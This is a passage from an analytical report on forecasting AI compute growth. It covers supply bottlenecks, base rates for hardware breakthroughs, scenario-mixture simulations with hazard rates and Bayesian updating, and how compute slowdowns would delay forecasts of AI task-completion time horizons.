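| Money | 1.8× a year | Months, if lenders agree | 2028–2030 |
| Memory and packaging | About 2.5× in total memory speed, if designs stay balanced | Several years | Already binding, worst in 2027 |
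| Chip factories | About 1.65× in chips made for AI | 2 years to expand, 4–5 to build | 2029–2032 |
| Power | 1.8× a year | 2–3 years, less off the grid | 2028–2030 |
| Permits and opposition | Enough approved sites for the added power | Up to several years | Any time, by political decision |

A data centre needs all of its inputs at once, so the scarcest one sets the total:

compute = the smallest of S_i / a_i

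where S_i is the supply of input i available to AI and a_i is the amount needed per unit of compute. The level of supply matters here, and its growth rate alone can mislead. A Stanford course page lists energy capacity as growing 15% a year, more slowly than chips or memory, and concludes that usable compute grows 15% a year. Real capacity has grown many times faster, because AI began with a tiny share of the world's electricity and could take more.

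The smallest of several uncertain amounts tends to be lower than the median of any one of them. This weakens any argument that rules out the obstacles one at a time, as *AI in 2030* does. If five independent obstacles each have a 10% chance of stopping the trend, the chance that none does is 59%. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how they are related.

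The obstacles are related because investment in memory lines, chip factories and power plants depends on confidence in AI, and suppliers of all three build too little when they doubt that the boom will last. Financing also links them, since Broadcom and Google have promised to cover part of the losses if payments for Anthropic's chips and data centres stop. They would probably have to do so just as their own sales to AI companies fell.

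Suppose that memory and power each have a 20% chance of holding compute growth below 2× a year. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that suppliers turn cautious. If they do, each input has a 60% chance of falling short, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. The overall chance for each is still 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20%, but the combinations change:

| Outcome | If independent | With the shared cause |
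|---|---|---|
| Neither falls short | 64% | 68% |
| Exactly one falls short | 32% | 24% |
| Both fall short | 4% | 8% |

Treating memory and power shortages as independent slightly overstates the chance of at least one, at 36% instead of 32%, and halves the estimated chance of both. Having both is harder to escape, because relieving one leaves the other in place. Because the two shortages share a cause, each is also a warning of the other. Once memory has fallen short, the chance of a power shortage rises from 20% to 40%.

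Some constraints would ease others. If investors withdrew, memory and power would soon be plentiful, so a forecaster who adds the probability of a financing crisis to that of a memory shortage counts some futures twice. It helps to assign probabilities to weak and strong spending first, then ask which supplies would run short in each case.

If chips keep improving as usual, a reasonable estimate for the chance of a slowdown between 2026 and 2031 is about 25%, though anything from 15% to 40% is defensible. Most of that risk comes from money. Growth would slow enough if spending reached the $1.3 trillion expected for 2027 and then stayed flat, which is plausible if revenue growth fades while the companies depend on lenders. Shortages of memory, factories or power would rarely cause a slowdown by themselves, since suppliers need to expand by only slightly more than 10% a year to keep growth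 above the threshold. But those shortages make growth of 2.5× a year hard to sustain, so a forecaster who starts from that trend should probably lower the five-year median to about 2×.

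## Estimating the chance of a hardware breakthrough

On the long-run trend of 1.35× a year, price-performance grows about 4.5-fold in five years. A breakthrough has to beat that at least tenfold, which would mean 45-fold growth, or 2.1× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists an older estimate in which a tenfold gain takes 14.7 years, almost twice as long as at 1.35× a year. Using that slower trend would lower the threshold to 22-fold growth over five years.

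### How often computing has jumped above its trend

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimated the cost of computation from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost for 235 devices and allowed its slope to change every ten years from 1945. The table converts his results into growth in price-performance. The second column lists the technologies of each period, but Nordhaus did not estimate their effects separately.

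| Period | Technology coming into use | Growth per year | After five years, relative to the previous trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Relays, then vacuum tubes (valves) | 1.57× | 9× |
| 1955–65 | Transistors | 1.53× | 0.9× |
| 1965–75 | Integrated circuits | 1.44× | 0.7× |
| 1975–85 | Early microprocessors | 1.24× | 0.5× |
| 1985–95 | Mass-market microprocessor machines | 2.10× | 14× |
| 1995–2006 | Later microprocessors | 1.84× | 0.5× |

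Only two periods come close to a breakthrough. The 1940s jump was just under tenfold, but its 90% interval runs from about 5× to 16×. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as that of 1900–39, but a calculation was only 3.6 times cheaper because the first electronic computers were so expensive.

The jump after 1985 passes the threshold mainly because the decade before it was slow. Measured against average growth from 1945 to 1980, the jump was about 6×. The microprocessor was already 14 years old by then. Nordhaus changed benchmarks in the mid-1980s, which may have exaggerated the jump, although he found no drift in his index over the whole record.

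There was no clear jump after 2006 either. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, include new chip types and cloud computing, and find that computing costs kept falling rapidly, but more slowly from the mid-2010s. Gargini (2023) writes in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* that graphics processors (GPUs) returned computing performance to its historical trend. Transistors had done much the same when they replaced valves. New technologies have mostly kept the trend going, so a forecast that the trend will continue already assumes several of them.

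### What counts as a case

GPUs look much more like a breakthrough when measured only on work that suits them. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) puts their peak speed and memory bandwidth at about ten times those of ordinary processors. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a further gain of up to tenfold in price-performance from specialised features such as shorter number formats. Counting both gains, along with the jumps of 1945 and 1985, gives four breakthroughs in about 80 years, while a strict reading of the definition gives one or none.

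Studying other technologies gives a larger sample, but with a different threshold for what counts as a breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and found that 12 contained a clear jump worth at least a century of earlier progress. Each trend averaged about 0.001 such jumps per year, which implies about a 0.5% chance of one in five years. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

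That bound doesn't apply to chips, because a century of progress at 1.35× a year would be a gain of about 10^13. A tenfold gain is 7.7 years of progress at that rate, less than the ten-year minimum for AI Impacts' smaller category. A breakthrough in chips should therefore be more common than the jumps in AI Impacts' headline figure. About 42% of the promising technology categories in *A prior for technological discontinuities* contained a jump, but a comment on the paper points out that each category covers many technologies, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

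### A small probability from few or no events

Suppose breakthroughs occur independently at an unknown constant rate, and k of them occurred in n years. With a standard family of priors for the rate, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − (n / (n + t))^(k + a)

where a describes the prior. Setting a = 1 treats all rates as equally likely in advance, and a = 0.5, known as the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates. The table uses n = 80.

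| Cases counted | Five years, a = 0.5 | Five years, a = 1 | Ten years, a = 0.5 | Ten years, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| 4 | 24% | 26% | 41% | 44% |

The choice of prior doubles the estimated chance of a breakthrough if the forecaster counts no past cases, but it hardly matters if they count four. With four, the decision about what to count as a case matters far more. Even if there were no breakthroughs in 80 years, the underlying rate could be fairly high. At 3.7% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 years and a 17% chance of a breakthrough in the next five.

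The strict count fits the definition better, so a reasonable starting range for the chance of a breakthrough is 3% to 9% over five years and 6% to 16% over ten. Forecasters can then adjust the estimate up or down based on the state of the candidate technologies.

### The main candidates

**Three-dimensional chips** stack memory and logic in layers, so data travels a shorter distance over many more connections. Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) describes a prototype that a commercial factory built layer by layer on one wafer. It was about four times as fast as a comparable flat chip. In simulations, taller versions improved performance by up to 12×, and the researchers see a path to gains of 100× to 1,000× in energy-delay product (energy used multiplied by time taken). For example, doing the same work ten times as fast with a tenth of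 the energy would be a 100× gain.

The measured gain is less impressive next to current AI chips. *Technical Session at IEDM* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) lists a 90/130 nm process for the stacked chip, about two decades old, and the flat chip it was compared with used similar technology. Manufacturers would have to repeat the result with modern transistors, remove heat from the inner layers and keep defects rare in every layer. The heat problem may be easing, since *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other* (McEachran, 2026) reports a three-layer silicon chip that does not overheat.

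Stacked transistors are closer to production, but their expected gains are smaller. *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM presented a "0.7 nm" design made from two bonded wafers, and that IBM expects the approach to allow at least a decade of further scaling. *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* (Shilov, 2026) puts the performance gain over IBM's 2 nm design at up to 50%. Wccftech reports that imec expects 0.7 nm technology around 2034. A 50% gain over the nine years from the start of 2 nm production to 2034 would be less than 5% a year.

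New channel materials are at an earlier stage. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) describes how imec, ASML and TSMC used standard production tools to build transistors from sheets a few atoms thick on a full-size wafer. About 94% of the transistors worked. At that rate, about 20 billion of the 336 billion transistors in Nvidia's Rubin chip would fail.

**Optical computing** uses light to carry data or do arithmetic. A light beam's brightness can represent a number, and passing the beam through an adjustable component multiplies that number by another. Optical links are already spreading, and Gargini traces their progress from connecting machines towards connecting chips. Optical arithmetic is much further behind. In 2025 the company Lightmatter demonstrated a processor that ran standard AI models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a fifteenth of an H100's speed.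 Optical components are far larger than transistors, and the system has to convert data between light and electricity because its memory is electronic.

**In-memory computing** does arithmetic where the data is stored. In the analogue version, each memory cell holds one of the model's weights as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up along a shared wire. The array can therefore do many multiplications and additions at once without moving the weights. Research chips, including a 64-core one from IBM in 2023, have run small image-recognition models this way. But the currents are noisy, the converters between analogue and digital signals take up space and power, and large models have far more weights than these chips can hold. The method suits running trained models better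 than training them, because training repeatedly rewrites the weights.

**Superconducting computing** replaces transistors with junctions that switch very quickly and use very little energy. The junctions work only near absolute zero, where removing one watt of heat takes hundreds of watts of power. The largest circuits have about a million junctions, compared with hundreds of billions of transistors in an AI chip. A laboratory record can also have little commercial effect. AI Impacts estimates that a material discovered in 1987 raised the highest superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the previous rate, but nearly four decades later no one makes superconducting processors for AI in volume.

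**Reversible computing** avoids erasing information, because erasure always uses some energy, and recovers much of the charge that ordinary circuits discard. Small test chips have recovered part of their switching energy. The savings are largest when circuits switch slowly, so a buyer would need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

The energy savings from superconducting or reversible computing would, on their own, improve price-performance only slightly. An H100's electricity over five years costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so free electricity would raise total price-performance by only about 10%. A larger gain would require chips that are cheaper, or that can pack in much more computing power because they produce less heat.

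**Quantum computing** could greatly speed up some problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers. In 2024 Google showed that adding more quantum bits to its error-correction scheme made errors rarer, which is a requirement for useful machines. But quantum operations are slow and expensive, and no known method gives a large speed-up for the ordinary matrix arithmetic that AI data centres mostly do. Quantum computing therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of a breakthrough as defined here, even if it succeeds on the problems it suits.

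### From a prototype to a change in the total

Technologies have usually taken a decade or more to get from a first demonstration to volume production. The transistor took only six to nine years to get from its demonstration in 1947 to use in computers by 1953 to 1956. EUV lithography took 33 years. According to *EUV Lithography*, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT first demonstrated it in 1986, and AT&T printed 50 nm patterns with it in 1990, but volume production began only in 2019. CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the start of commercialisation to 2010, nine years before volume production.

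Gargini, who chaired the industry roadmap, has a rule of thumb that research takes about ten years and manufacturers need another five (reported from a talk in McLellan, 2017, *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*). More money pays for more people and equipment, "but you can't buy more time". McLellan also recalls that in about 2015 industry experts predicted that none of the new academic transistor ideas would be ready for volume production before about 2025. That was a good forecast, as carbon nanotubes and tunnelling transistors still aren't in volume production.

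New hardware can face delays even when it doesn't need a new factory process. GPUs were made in existing factories, but Nvidia launched its first programmable one in 2001 and CUDA, its general programming platform, only in 2006, according to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024). Del Sozzo and colleagues date built-in 16-bit arithmetic to 2016. Much of the time went into developing software and finding enough buyers.

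Memory and networking have to improve too. If arithmetic takes half of a job's running time, a processor that is 100 times faster only about halves the total. Memory also accounts for most of the component cost of AI chips, so even a free processor would cut that cost by no more than 37%. These limits favour three-dimensional and in-memory designs over those that speed up only the arithmetic.

A new chip also has to win a large share of spending before it changes the total. If it offers R times the performance per dollar and takes a share s of spending, average price-performance rises by a factor of

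1 + s × (R − 1)

If a new chip offers 10 times the performance per dollar (R = 10) and takes 20% of spending, average performance per dollar rises by a factor of 2.8. A tenfold rise in the average would need a 100% share, or a 31% share for a chip that is 30 times better. In Epoch AI's data for late 2024, Google's TPU v6e had about six times the performance per dollar of the H100 but accounted for only 2% of spending. Much of the difference in performance per dollar came from Nvidia's profit margin. The TPU's share was small because Google kept the chips for its own cloud, not because buyers overlooked them.

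A rough calculation combines these steps. It assumes that the delay from demonstration to volume is lognormal with a median of 12 years and σ of 0.6, which gives an 80% range of 6 to 26 years. A technology demonstrated today then has a 7% chance of reaching volume within five years and a 38% chance within ten. The calculation also assumes a 30% chance that one of today's candidates is good enough, and a 50% chance that it then wins enough of the market in time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of a breakthrough of about 1% by 2031 and 6% by 2036. Most of the inputs are guesses, but a much higher figure for 2031 would be hard to justify, because a technology that dominates sales by then should already be close to production.

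### AI-assisted chip research

AI could shorten these delays. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaChip, a system that arranges circuit blocks, shortened the wiring in one TPU generation by about 6% compared with human designers' layouts. In 2025 it reported that another system, AlphaEvolve, had simplified a circuit for a future TPU and made an important software routine 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These gains are far short of tenfold. Current gains are probably larger because today's models are much more capable. But most of this work improves existing technology, which helps sustain the trend.

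The usual reply to hopes of rapid progress is that fabrication and testing take physical time. A wafer needs about three months or more to pass through a leading-edge factory, so ten rounds of making and testing take at least two and a half years. If a share f of development time is physical and AI speeds up the rest by a factor s, the total time is multiplied by

f + (1 − f) / s

If f is 60% and s is 10, development takes 64% of the original time, and no increase in s could bring that below 60%. The reply is right about the length of each round, but better simulation could also lower f by reducing the number of rounds. Nobody has measured how large that reduction could be for a new chip technology.

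Shortening the whole delay to 64% of its length reduces its median from 12 years to 7.7. The rough calculation then gives a 4% chance of a breakthrough by 2031 and 10% by 2036. The 2031 figure errs on the high side because it assumes that AI gives the full speed-up from now on and that factories and customers adapt faster too.

Given the historical counts and the state of the candidates, a breakthrough chance of about 3% by 2031 and 10% by 2036 seems reasonable, though 1% to 8% is defensible for 2031 and 4% to 20% for 2036. These figures are for a breakthrough that changes what buyers get for their money. The chance that somebody announces a tenfold gain in a laboratory by 2031 is close to 100%.

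### Whether a stall would make a breakthrough more likely

A stall in ordinary chips makes alternatives more attractive because the chips they have to beat are improving more slowly. Suppose a new technology is ten times better than today's chips but needs eight years to reach the market. If ordinary chips improve 1.35× a year, they will be 11 times better by then and the new technology will have no advantage. If they improve only 1.1× a year, the new technology will still be almost five times better than they are.

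Fear of a stall has also led to more research funding before. Gargini recounts that as the insulating layer in transistors approached its limit, the US government allocated more than $400 million to nanotechnology research in 2001, and worldwide funding soon reached about $1 billion. Strained silicon went into production in 2003, a new gate insulator in 2007 and a new transistor shape in 2011. But researchers had proposed at least two of the three long before the industry needed them, and together they kept the trend going without raising it tenfold.

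A stall should raise the chance of a breakthrough only slightly at first. Research funded in response to a stall in 2028 would mostly reach the market in the late 2030s, and a stall that reduced chip makers' profits could leave less money for research. If a stall begins soon, it seems reasonable to raise the chance of a breakthrough by 2036 from 10% to perhaps 13% and leave the 2031 figure unchanged. Before the stall starts, a forecaster should also set the trend against which a breakthrough will be measured. Otherwise, an ordinary recovery could count as a breakthrough, as the one after 1985 nearly does.

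## Combining slowdown, continuation and acceleration in one distribution

A chip stall, a slowdown and a breakthrough each have their own estimated chance, but a planner needs one distribution for the growth of total compute. Forecasters can build it in five steps:

1. Define scenarios that exclude each other and together cover every outcome.
2. Give each scenario a growth rate, or a distribution of growth rates.
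3. Set the hazard rate, the chance in each year that growth leaves its current path if it hasn't done so already.
4. Add noise for measurement error and for ordinary good and bad years.
5. Simulate many possible futures and sort the results.

Slowdown, continuation and acceleration of total compute are mutually exclusive. A hardware stall can happen alongside any of them, so it is better modeled as a change in the hazard rate, the chance that a slowdown starts in a given year, than as a fourth scenario. If chips are stalled in 7% of years, and a slowdown has an 11% chance of starting in a normal year and a 25% chance in a stall year, the overall hazard rate is 0.93 × 11% + 0.07 × 25%, or about 12%.

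To simulate one future, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each year. With hazards of 12% for a slowdown and 3% for an acceleration, a number below 0.12 starts a slowdown, a number from 0.12 to 0.15 starts an acceleration, and a higher number leaves growth unchanged. Ten thousand simulated futures are enough to estimate a 10% probability to within about 0.6 percentage points.

### A worked five-year forecast

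This example uses illustrative inputs. It forecasts the AI computing capacity added in a year, as a multiple of what buyers added five years earlier. Annual additions grow 2.5× a year, You's estimate of the recent rate, until a break. At the start of each year before a break, there is a 12% chance that growth falls permanently to 1.4× and a 3% chance that it rises permanently to 4×.

Each year, growth has an 85% chance of continuing without a break, so the chance of no break in five years is 0.85^5, or 44%. The chance that a slowdown starts in year k is 0.85^(k−1) × 0.12, and computing power then grows by a factor of 2.5^(k−1) × 1.4^(6−k) over the five years. There are only 11 possible paths, so they can be worked out by hand.

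| Path | Probability | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow from year 1 | 12.0% | 5.4× |
| Slow from year 2 | 10.2% | 9.6× |
| Slow from year 3 | 8.7% | 17× |
| Slow from year 4 | 7.4% | 31× |
| Slow from year 5 | 6.3% | 55× |
| No break | 44.4% | 98× |
| Fast from year 5 | 1.6% | 156× |
| Fast from year 4 | 1.8% | 250× |
| Fast from year 3 | 2.2% | 400× |
| Fast from year 2 | 2.6% | 640× |
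| Fast from year 1 | 3.0% | 1,024× |

Growth slows at some point in about 45% of futures and accelerates in 11%. But the whole period counts as a slowdown only if computing power grows less than tenfold, which happens if growth slows in the first two years but not if it slows later. The probability of a slowdown over the whole period is therefore 22%.

The fastest paths in the table are unrealistic. If chips improve 1.4× a year, 1,024-fold growth requires 190 times as much spending. The four largest buyers plan to spend $730 billion in 2026, and 190 times that is about $140 trillion a year, more than the world economy produces today. Only a breakthrough in chips could make such growth affordable. A real forecast should assume that the fast rate slows after a year or two, which would mostly lower the top 5% of the distribution.

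### Adding noise and reading off quantiles

Suppose the growth measured in any one year has noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 in log₁₀, a factor of 1.3 either way. The noise's effect on the five-year figure depends on its source. Measurement error affects only the first and last values, so it stays at 0.12 however long the forecast runs. Real variation in growth accumulates, reaching 0.12 × √5, or 0.27, after five years.

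| Quantile | No noise | Measurement error only | Real yearly variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4× | 6.6× | 6.2× |
| 25% | 17× | 16× | 16× |
| 50% | 98× | 73× | 60× |
| 75% | 98× | 110× | 130× |
| 90% | 156× | 190× | 280× |

Without noise, every quantile between 45% and 88% is exactly 98×. Noise spreads that block out and lowers the median, because much more probability lies below the block than above it. The rest of the example uses the last column, which seems the most realistic because yearly growth in memory-chip production has varied by about 0.11 in log₁₀. The noise should cover only ordinary years, to avoid counting breaks twice.

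### One lognormal or a mixture

The mean of the 11 outcomes is 115×, not far above the 98× of unbroken growth. Slowdown and acceleration roughly cancel out in the mean, but only because a few enormous outcomes raise it so much. The acceleration paths have 11% of the probability and supply more than half of the mean.

Suppose this forecaster instead uses a single lognormal distribution with a mean of 115× and the usual yearly variation. Its median is 95× and its 90% range is 34× to 260×. The chance of growth below tenfold is then about 1 in 8,000, compared with 17% in the mixture. The chance of growth above 390×, or 3.3× a year, is 1% instead of 7%.

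A lognormal wide enough to match the full spread of the mixture does much better, giving 14% and 8% for the same two events, though its median of 49× is a little low. It may be good enough for a rough range. But forecasters can't update it properly after a bad year, because it has no separate slowdown scenario whose probability they could raise.

A mixture can also have two peaks. With measurement error only, the distribution on a logarithmic scale has its highest peak near 98× and a lower one near 6×. Outcomes around 40×, which a grid operator might plan for as a compromise, are among the least likely between the two peaks. With real yearly variation, the lower peak almost disappears into a flat shoulder between about 10× and 25×.

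Combining two equally likely bell curves of the same width usually produces two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Uncertainty about when the growth trend will break also fills the gap between the peaks, because late slowdowns lead to outcomes in the middle. Two clear peaks are therefore most likely when the outcome depends on a single event in the near future, such as a vote on a national limit on data-centre construction.

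### Choosing the hazard rate

To match the earlier estimate of about a 25% chance of a slowdown by 2031, this model needs a yearly hazard of about 18%. That estimate refers to growth over the whole period, which a late break hardly affects. Simply converting 25% over five years to a yearly hazard gives 5.6%, since 0.944^5 is 0.75. This is about a third of the hazard needed, and it would be right only if a break at any time in the five years counted as a slowdown. The example's yearly hazard of 12% gives a 17% chance of a slowdown, near the low end of the defensible range of 15% to 40%.

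A 3% chance of a breakthrough over five years is only about 0.6% a year, so most of the example's 3% annual chance of acceleration has to come from surges in spending like the one in 2023.

The hazard is itself uncertain, and each year without a break is weak evidence that it is low. If annual slowdown hazards of 6% and 18% start out equally likely, one year without a slowdown raises the probability of the lower one from 50% to 53%, so it would take many such years to show that the risk was small.

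### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6.2× | 60× | 280× |
| Slowdown hazard 6% | 11× | 85× | 310× |
| Slowdown hazard 24% | 4.2× | 21× | 200× |
| Slow rate 1.2× a year | 3.1× | 56× | 280× |
| Slow rate 1.8× a year | 18× | 69× | 280× |
| Rate before a break 2.2× a year | 5.7× | 34× | 160× |
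| Horizon of 3 years | 3.3× | 13× | 31× |
| Horizon of 10 years | 30× | 800× | 160,000× |

The slowdown hazard has the largest effect on the five-year median, which is four times as high at a hazard of 6% as at 24%. The slow rate hardly changes the median but changes the 10% quantile by a factor of six. Somebody deciding whether a power plant would still pay for itself in a bad case should therefore spend more time estimating how slow growth would be in a slowdown than how likely a slowdown is.

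The growth rate before a break deserves as much care as the hazard. Lowering that rate from 2.5× to 2.2× a year nearly halves the example's median total growth of 60×, which reduces the annual equivalent from 2.3× to about 2.0×. The lower median is a better central forecast because money, memory and power are in short supply.

The forecast horizon has by far the largest effect on the width of the distribution. The 90% quantile is about 9 times the 10% quantile after three years, 45 times after five and more than 5,000 times after ten. The ten-year figures are unusable as a forecast because nobody could pay for a 160,000-fold expansion without extraordinary progress in chips. They show that the assumption that a break lasts "for good" is too strong over a decade. The chance of no break falls to 20% after ten years, so a ten-year forecast depends more on what happens after a break than on the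 present trend.

### Recovery and temporary breaks

Suppose instead that in each year after a slowdown starts, growth has a 25% chance of returning to 2.5×, after which it stays there. Before noise is added, the chance of less than tenfold growth in five years falls from 22% to 9%. The chance that growth slows at some point is still 45%, but fewer of those slowdowns last long enough to keep five-year growth below tenfold.

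After a temporary slowdown, compute stays below its earlier trend even if the growth rate recovers. If compute normally grows 2.5× a year, one year at 1.4× leaves it a factor of 1.8 below that trend, which is a delay of almost eight months. The delay disappears only if buyers catch up afterwards, for example because they had postponed orders until a new chip came out. It therefore helps to distinguish between lasting slow growth, a pause without catching up, and a pause followed by catching up.

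The cause of the slowdown best indicates which case applies. A lull between chip generations should end within about a year, and buyers may well catch up. After a financial crisis, recovery could take several years while lenders regain confidence, although the factories and power connections would remain. A physical limit might not lift at all. A single recovery rate of 25% is a compromise between these, and a separate rate for each cause would be better.

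If growth can slow and recover repeatedly, fast and slow periods would average out over several decades and the distribution would return to one peak. With a 12% chance of slowing each year and a 25% chance of recovering, and leaving acceleration aside, growth would be slow in about a third of all years, and average growth would settle near 2.1× a year. Over five years, there is seldom time for more than one break, so the separate scenarios still matter.

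### Updating the forecast after a weak year

Suppose that computing capacity added in the first year grows only 1.7×. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each scenario, multiplying its old probability by how likely the observation would be if that scenario were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

For a bell curve, the relative likelihood is exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance between the observed and expected growth in standard deviations. In log₁₀, growth of 1.7× is 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the slow rate and 0.40 for the trend. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.12, growth of 1.7× is 0.7 standard deviations above the slow rate and 1.4 below the trend.

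| Growth path in year 1 | Before | Relative likelihood of 1.7× | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 1.4× | 12% | 0.78 | 0.094 | 23% |
| No break, 2.5× | 85% | 0.38 | 0.321 | 77% |
| Fast, 4× | 3% | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

The chance that the slowdown has begun rises from 12% to only 23%, because the trend started with seven times the slowdown's probability and the observation is only about twice as likely under the slowdown, even though it looks much more like a slowdown than like the trend. Even growth of exactly 1.4× would raise the chance to no more than 56%.

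A second year at 1.7× would raise that probability to 50%, and a third to 73%. These figures include the chance of a new break each year and treat the noise as independent between years. If the noise is mostly measurement error, two weak years in a row are stronger evidence than these figures imply, because an estimate that is too low at the end of one year makes the next year's growth look too high. Two weak years are weaker evidence if ordinary bad years tend to come in runs.

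Better data can matter more than waiting. If the noise were 0.06 instead of 0.12, the same first year would raise the chance of a slowdown to 72%. The cause of a weak year also matters. Even on trend, a weak year is fairly likely during a lull between chip generations, so it should move the forecast less than the table suggests. Cancelled orders or failed bond sales should move it more, provided the forecaster doesn't count the same drop in demand twice.

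### What the shape does to a forecast of AI capabilities

Compute forecasts often feed into forecasts of AI capabilities, which a slowdown affects unevenly. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. In its original data, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

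The model starts from two sources of progress, training compute C and better algorithms A:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

All growth rates here are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes the returns to running more experiments. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into

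growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and his co-authors infer that γ is constant. If it is, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They tested this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses nearly the same algorithms at several sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. Two families are not much evidence, and the curve flattened slightly at the top.

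#### How far the dates move

If compute stays on its trend, the model has AI completing month-long tasks half the time in 2029. If compute follows OpenAI's projected spending, which slows growth from about 2028, the date moves to 2033. For an 80% success rate the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen at the slow rate. If a milestone is due in D years and growth falls to a fraction φ of its old logarithmic rate after s years, the delay is

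(D − s) × (1/φ − 1)

In the worked example, a fall from 2.5× to 1.4× a year makes φ equal to 0.37. The delay is therefore 1.7 years for each year of on-trend progress that was still to come. For a milestone due in four years, the same hazards give these results:

- There is a 52% chance that it arrives on time.
- There is a 10% chance that it arrives early, by 4 to 16 months.
- There is a 38% chance that it arrives late, by 1.7 to 6.9 years.

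The median date doesn't move, but the mean date is 1.7 years later, so reporting only the median would miss the long delays. Using average logarithmic growth instead of the mixture would give a delay of about eight months, which none of the paths produces. The calculation assumes that the developer's compute slows in the same proportion as the world's, which may not be true while leading laboratories are still increasing their share.

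#### The assumptions behind the dates

The most doubtful assumption is that compute alone limits research. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI without needing much more compute. Whitfill and his co-authors also tried a version with human researchers as a second input. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, because the number of researchers kept rising. The change is small because human staff grow slowly, at 1.6× a year in their figures for OpenAI, but the number of AI researchers could grow much faster.

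The delays could also be too short if each further increase in compute adds less to the horizon than the last, which the flattening at the top weakly suggests. In that case, a slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. The model also assumes that operations per dollar keep improving as they did from 2018 to 2025, so it allows for a spending slowdown but not for a chip stall at the same time.

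#### What has happened since

Time horizons have grown faster than the old trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working month is 167 hours, month-long tasks are 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach them around September 2027 at the new pace and in mid-2028 at the old one, both before 2029.

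The level of the measured time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis. However, a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of growth at the new pace. Fithian (2026) writes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore easier than it looked, which is a reason not to extend the whole trend since 2019 without adjustment.

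Performance on real work may be much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' internal figures. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months at the new pace and three years at the old one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The 2027 and 2028 dates are therefore best read as applying to well-specified software tasks.

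Faster compute growth explains only part of the acceleration. In the data behind the model, OpenAI's research compute and its time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3× a year. By You's estimates, compute spending grows 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic. Combined with chips that improve 1.35× a year, this implies that compute grows roughly 4× to 5.4× a year. Under the model's rule, the horizon should then double every five to six months, rather than every 3.6 months.

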